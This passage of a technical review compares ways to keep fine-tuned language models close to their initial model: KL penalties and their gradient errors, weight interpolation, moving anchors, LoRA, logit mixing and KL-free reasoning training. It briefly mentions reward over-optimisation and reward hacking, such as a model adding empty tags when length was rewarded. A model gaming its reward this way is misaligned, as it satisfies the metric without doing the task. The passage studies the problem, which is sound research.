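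These figures are only illustrative because they assume independent rewards, whereas real reward models generalise between similar answers. The general shape held in experiments with a 70-billion-weight gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, where the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The experiments used best-of-N sampling and direct tilting of the initial model by the reward, not reinforcement learning.

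Ramé and colleagues let their runs on Gemma 7B reach a KL of 200. Even with a billion comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is only 21, so under this law a policy with a KL of 200 could do no better than an ideal one with a KL of 21. Some of the excess KL probably doesn't improve the answers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N sampling, which reaches only 5.9 when it picks the best of 1,000 answers. They therefore advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across different methods. A weight-space method that removes wasted drift would look better on a reward–KL plot without producing better answers.

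### Errors in computing the penalty

Some penalised baselines may have been weak because their code did not compute the intended penalty. The original recipe includes the log-ratio log(π/π0) in the reward, but many newer implementations add an estimate of the KL to the loss and differentiate it. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that this generally gives the wrong gradient.

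Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The derivative of log π with respect to the first token's logit is 0.1 when the policy samples that token and −0.9 when it samples the other, so the average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The initial model's probability is constant, so its derivative is also zero. With the log-ratio in the loss, the penalty therefore adds noise to the gradient and on average does not pull the policy towards π0.

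In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested this placement and three others by training models with 7 and 8 billion weights on competition mathematics. Here w is π0/π for the sampled token.

| Estimate for each token | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| −log w | Correct gradient, stable | Wrong gradient, unstable |
| w − 1 − log w | Wrong gradient, collapse | Wrong gradient, stable |

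The version with the correct gradient gave better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

The bottom-right cell is the version GRPO made popular. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, point out that its gradient equals that of KL(π0‖π), the divergence that averages over the initial model's choices. In the film example, this divergence is 2.76 for model G, which had nearly stopped writing "dull", and 0.69 for model S, which had started writing "sublime". The usual KL gives almost exactly the same two values, but with the models swapped. GRPO's penalty therefore discourages losing variety more than producing strange new text, so a method that beats it won't necessarily beat PPO's penalty.

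Researchers also disagree about whether to apply the KL penalty to whole answers or single tokens. A whole-answer penalty penalises each token for all the divergence that follows it. Zhang and Ba argue that this does not help when chains of reasoning are long and rewards are reliable, and they penalise each token only for its own divergence. Shah and colleagues treat the whole-answer KL as the correct target, but their answers had at most 1,024 tokens, so each position may be right in its own setting.

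Other work reduces the noise in the estimates. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an unbiased gradient estimator that computes the divergence over all possible next tokens, not just the sampled one. Clipping extreme log-ratios is a cruder remedy. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that clipping reduces sampling noise but leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Weight interpolation avoids these problems because computing θ0 + ηδ requires no sampling.

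### Combining the reference penalty with step-size control

PPO also limits how far each update can move from the policy that generated the current batch of answers, a restraint that does not involve π0. Gao and colleagues saw less over-optimisation with this restraint than with an explicit KL penalty, and did not know why.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two restraints come into conflict. As the current policy π<sub>t</sub> moves away from π0, fewer policies remain close to both. They replace the restraints with one penalty:

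β[α KL(π‖π0) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π<sub>t</sub>)]

This is equivalent to a single KL penalty towards π<sub>0</sub><sup>α</sup>π<sub>t</sub><sup>1−α</sup>, the geometric mixture of the initial and current models. Weight interpolation approximates the same mixture, so their anchor is close to an interpolated model.

On a helpfulness task, PPO with this double penalty beat standard PPO in 59% of comparisons. The full method, which replaces PPO with weighted supervised training, beat the initial model in 92% of comparisons averaged over three tasks, compared with 85% for GRPO and 79% for PPO. These figures are averages of three runs on Qwen2-7B.

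The KL theory suggests that log(π<sub>t</sub>/π0) approaches r/(αβ), apart from a constant for each prompt, if each round reaches its optimum and the reward keeps the same scale. This is the optimum for an ordinary penalty of strength αβ, which is 0.005 at the paper's test values of β = 0.05 and α = 0.1. Any advantage over a fixed penalty of 0.005 must therefore come from more stable training on the way to that optimum. WARP's moving anchor does not approach such a limit. When the researchers set α to 0, the model wrote needlessly long answers and failed to end 8% of them, so even a small share of π0 in the anchor was useful.

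He and colleagues also report a better reward–KL frontier, but they plot their own method against the blended KL. If α is 0.1, a policy with a KL of 50 from π0 and 1 from π<sub>t</sub> appears at 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9 on the horizontal axis. An ordinary KL-penalised policy equally far from π0 appears at 50, so the plot cannot show that their method drifts less from the initial model.

### What each anchor constrains, what it costs and when its strength is chosen

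A KL penalty measures outputs on the training prompts, so it restrains weight changes only as far as they affect those outputs. Zhang and Ba provide the means to calculate this for a moving anchor. Take a direction in weight space in which the reward gradient is g and the Fisher value, which measures how strongly the outputs respond, is λ. With learning rate ε, the gap between the model and its moving average settles at

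εg / (1 − d + εβλ)

With d = 0.99, the gap is 100 steps' worth of movement where the outputs don't respond at all (λ = 0), and the model moves at full speed from then on. Where εβλ = 0.5, the gap is about two steps' worth, and the model then moves at 2% of full speed. Interpolation at η = 0.5 halves the total movement in both cases.

The best argument for acting on the weights is that a fine-tuning change could damage translation while hardly affecting answers to chat prompts, and a KL penalty computed on chat prompts would do little to prevent it. Optimisers such as Adam make such changes more likely because they divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a weight with little influence can move as far as an important one. However, interpolation also removes useful changes in the same proportion.

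The effect of an output penalty also depends on how it measures difference. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of an initial model that describes a picture as "cat". KL does not treat a policy that prefers "kitten" as closer to this model than one that prefers "table". Their penalty accounts for the distance between token meanings, which neither KL nor weight-space methods do, and they report that it outperforms KL.

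The methods differ in how much memory and compute they need. For a model with 7 billion weights in a 16-bit format, a KL penalty needs another 14 GB for the reference model and a forward pass over every answer. Elastic Reset stores the average and the initial weights, 28 GB in total, but these can stay in CPU memory. Interpolation needs only a saved copy of θ0. WARP needs the most compute, since it adds several training runs per round and still computes a KL penalty.

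A developer has to choose β before training but can choose η afterwards, which saves a lot of compute when training runs are long. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that replicating DeepSeek-R1's training on a model with only 1.5 billion weights takes at least 70,000 GPU hours. Trying five values of β would take five such runs, while trying five values of η takes one run and five evaluations. However, η only rescales what a run has already learned, whereas a penalty during training changes which answers the policy samples, and so what it learns.

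### How the weight-space studies compared methods

The table covers studies that compare a weight constraint, or an anchor made from averaged or updated weights, with a conventional penalty or a fixed reference.

| Study | Models | Baseline | Basis of comparison | Judge outside the training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noukhovitch and colleagues (resets) | Translation networks, GPT-2, LLaMA-7B | PPO or a KL penalty | Final reward and drift | Human translations, in the translation game |
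| Lin and colleagues (interpolation) | OpenLLaMA-3B, Zephyr-7B | PPO with β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, on the 3B model | Curves of reward against retained ability | GPT-4 and a public preference model, on the 7B model |
| Ramé and colleagues (merging) | Gemma 7B | β = 0, 0.01 and 0.1 | Curves of reward against KL | Pairwise scores against Mistral models |
| Lu, Yu and colleagues (online merging) | 1.8B to 8B | One KL-penalised result per model | Benchmark average and win rate | MT-Bench and AlpacaEval |
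| Gorbatovski and colleagues (updated reference) | Three Pythia models (up to 12B), Llama 3 8B | Fixed reference at several β | Curves of quality against KL | GPT-4 |
| Sun and colleagues (low-rank adaptation) | LLaMA-7B | β = 0.02 | Win rate, also plotted against KL | A pool of language models |

No row in the table combines a wide search over β, a comparison at equal drift and an outside judge for a method that moves the policy's own weights. Gorbatovski and colleagues come closest, but they changed only the reference, not the policy's weights. Lin and colleagues and Ramé and colleagues scored their main curves with the reward model used in training, and in an experiment by Gao and colleagues, a plot of that kind made the KL penalty look better than it was. Ramé and colleagues also ran a comparison with an outside judge, but it included no run with a fixed anchor.

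Most of the studies also searched β narrowly or not at all, so a better-tuned penalty might have closed some of the gaps. Repeated runs matter too, because Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β can end at quite different KL values. Sun and colleagues trained each configuration three times, and Ramé and colleagues repeated their merging experiment five times. The largest model in the table has 12 billion weights, so the evidence may not apply to much larger models.

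### Low-rank adaptation in place of the penalty

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the initial weights and learns a restricted change to them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses W + (s/k)BA, where B and A are thin matrices that share a dimension k (the rank) and s is a scaling factor. Sun and colleagues used k = 8 and s = 64 in the attention layers of LLaMA-7B, so they trained about 0.2% of the weights. They measured win rates against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the share of correct facts in biographies the models wrote.

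| Model | Win rate | Correct facts | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 37.0% | 39.7% | 121 |
| PPO on all weights, KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 248 |
| PPO with LoRA, KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 171 |
| PPO with LoRA, no penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 218 |

Removing the KL penalty did not lower the win rate. The researchers suggest that LoRA regularises the model by leaving most weights untouched, but they lacked the resources to run the necessary control, PPO on all weights without a penalty. Each win rate was measured on 805 prompts and has a standard error of nearly 2 points from the choice of prompts, so a difference of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance.

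LoRA did not keep the outputs close to the initial model either. Late in training, the KL was about six times as high without the penalty as with it. Win rates peaked at a KL of 0.05 to 0.12 per token and fell beyond that, so with LoRA too the developer needs to stop early or restrain the policy. Rank limits the directions in which the weights can change, but not how far they move. The scale matters as well, since reducing s from 64 to 1 lowered the win rate by about 6 points.

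LoRA does make interpolation easier. The change stays separate from θ0, so multiplying s by η after training gives exactly the interpolated model.

### Mixing logits and distilling the result

Mixing the logits of the initial and fine-tuned models lets you choose after training how close to stay to the initial model, and it doesn't assume that the network is linear in its weights. Liu and colleagues found that it worked better than averaging weights, but it requires running both models for every token. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by training one model to reproduce the mixed probabilities.

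Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, as the initial model and DeepScaleR as the fine-tuned one. Other developers had made DeepScaleR from the initial model with 3,800 GPU hours of training. Zhu and colleagues then trained the initial model for 200 steps to imitate a mixture of the two.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
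| Initial model | 30.0% | 19.6% | 80.2% | |
| DeepScaleR | 37.5% | 30.4% | 85.2% | 34% |
| Distilled, η = 0.5 | 38.3% | 28.8% | 83.7% | 17% |
| Distilled, η = 1.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 85.2% | 37% |
| Distilled, η = 2 | 37.5% | 28.3% | 85.0% | 42% |
| Distilled, η = 10 | 29.6% | 25.0% | 81.6% | 51% |

At η = 0.5 the model kept most of the gain in accuracy and half of the saving in tokens. At η = 1.5 its lead over DeepScaleR on AIME 2024 is small, at nine correct answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts each). The original fine-tuning still takes the most compute, but after that each new strength needs only a short training run.

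They also tested direct logit mixing on chat models trained with DPO. Extrapolating to η = 2 raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 20.2% to 28.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 25.2% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. It lowered the scores of two smaller models, but the paper prints identical results for both (4.50% length-adjusted and 4.97% raw), so at least one model's figures were probably copied by mistake.

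Mixing hidden states (the network's internal values) is riskier. When Zhu and colleagues merged two sets of them in early layers, the model often produced only repeated exclamation marks. Later layers respond nonlinearly to the output of early ones, and this nonlinearity is also a danger for weight interpolation.

### Reasoning models trained without a reference penalty

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a program tests whether an answer is right, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. It omits the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge substantially from its initial model, so there is no need to keep the two close.

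Several other groups had also left out the KL penalty by May 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among the recipes without the penalty, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept it. Teams reported good results both with and without it. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) also found only a small difference between training with and without the penalty on Qwen3-1.7B.

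*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a case where the KL penalty did harm. The developers trained a model in two stages and kept the original model as the reference throughout. In the second stage, a penalty with β = 0.001 pulled the policy back until its KL from the original was almost zero, and its score on AIME 2024 stopped improving. They used the version of the penalty that GRPO made popular, which has an incorrect gradient, so the failure is weaker evidence against a penalty in the reward. A moving anchor would have avoided this particular problem, because it would have been reset to the current model at the start of the second stage.

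Other tasks need the penalty. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it and that β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for its own certainty instead of checking its answers, and the model was most accurate with a moderate penalty. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty can also stabilise asynchronous training, in which the model learns from answers that an older version of itself wrote.

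Moving anchors have had some success with checkable rewards. Zhang and Ba combined one with a more precise token-level KL estimate and raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. With a 3-billion-weight model that answers questions using a search engine, accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. These main comparisons change both the anchor and the estimator, so they do not show how much the moving anchor contributed.

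Checkable rewards weaken the case for any anchor because they leave less room for reward hacking, but some reasons to anchor remain. The visual-spatial model learned to add empty tags to its answers when the developers rewarded length. Training on mathematics can also change how a model writes or make it lose abilities that the checker never tests. However, there may be little drift to prevent, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that GRPO without a KL penalty caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

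Interpolation suits these recipes because it needs no reference model during training. A developer can train with no penalty, keep θ0 on disk and test several values of η afterwards on both mathematics and ordinary writing. None of the studies in the table above trained on right-or-wrong rewards, so they do not show how much this would reduce accuracy. One risk is that the model's behavior may change abruptly with η, as it did in the Qwen3 mixtures described earlier, which switched between answering directly and reasoning at length.
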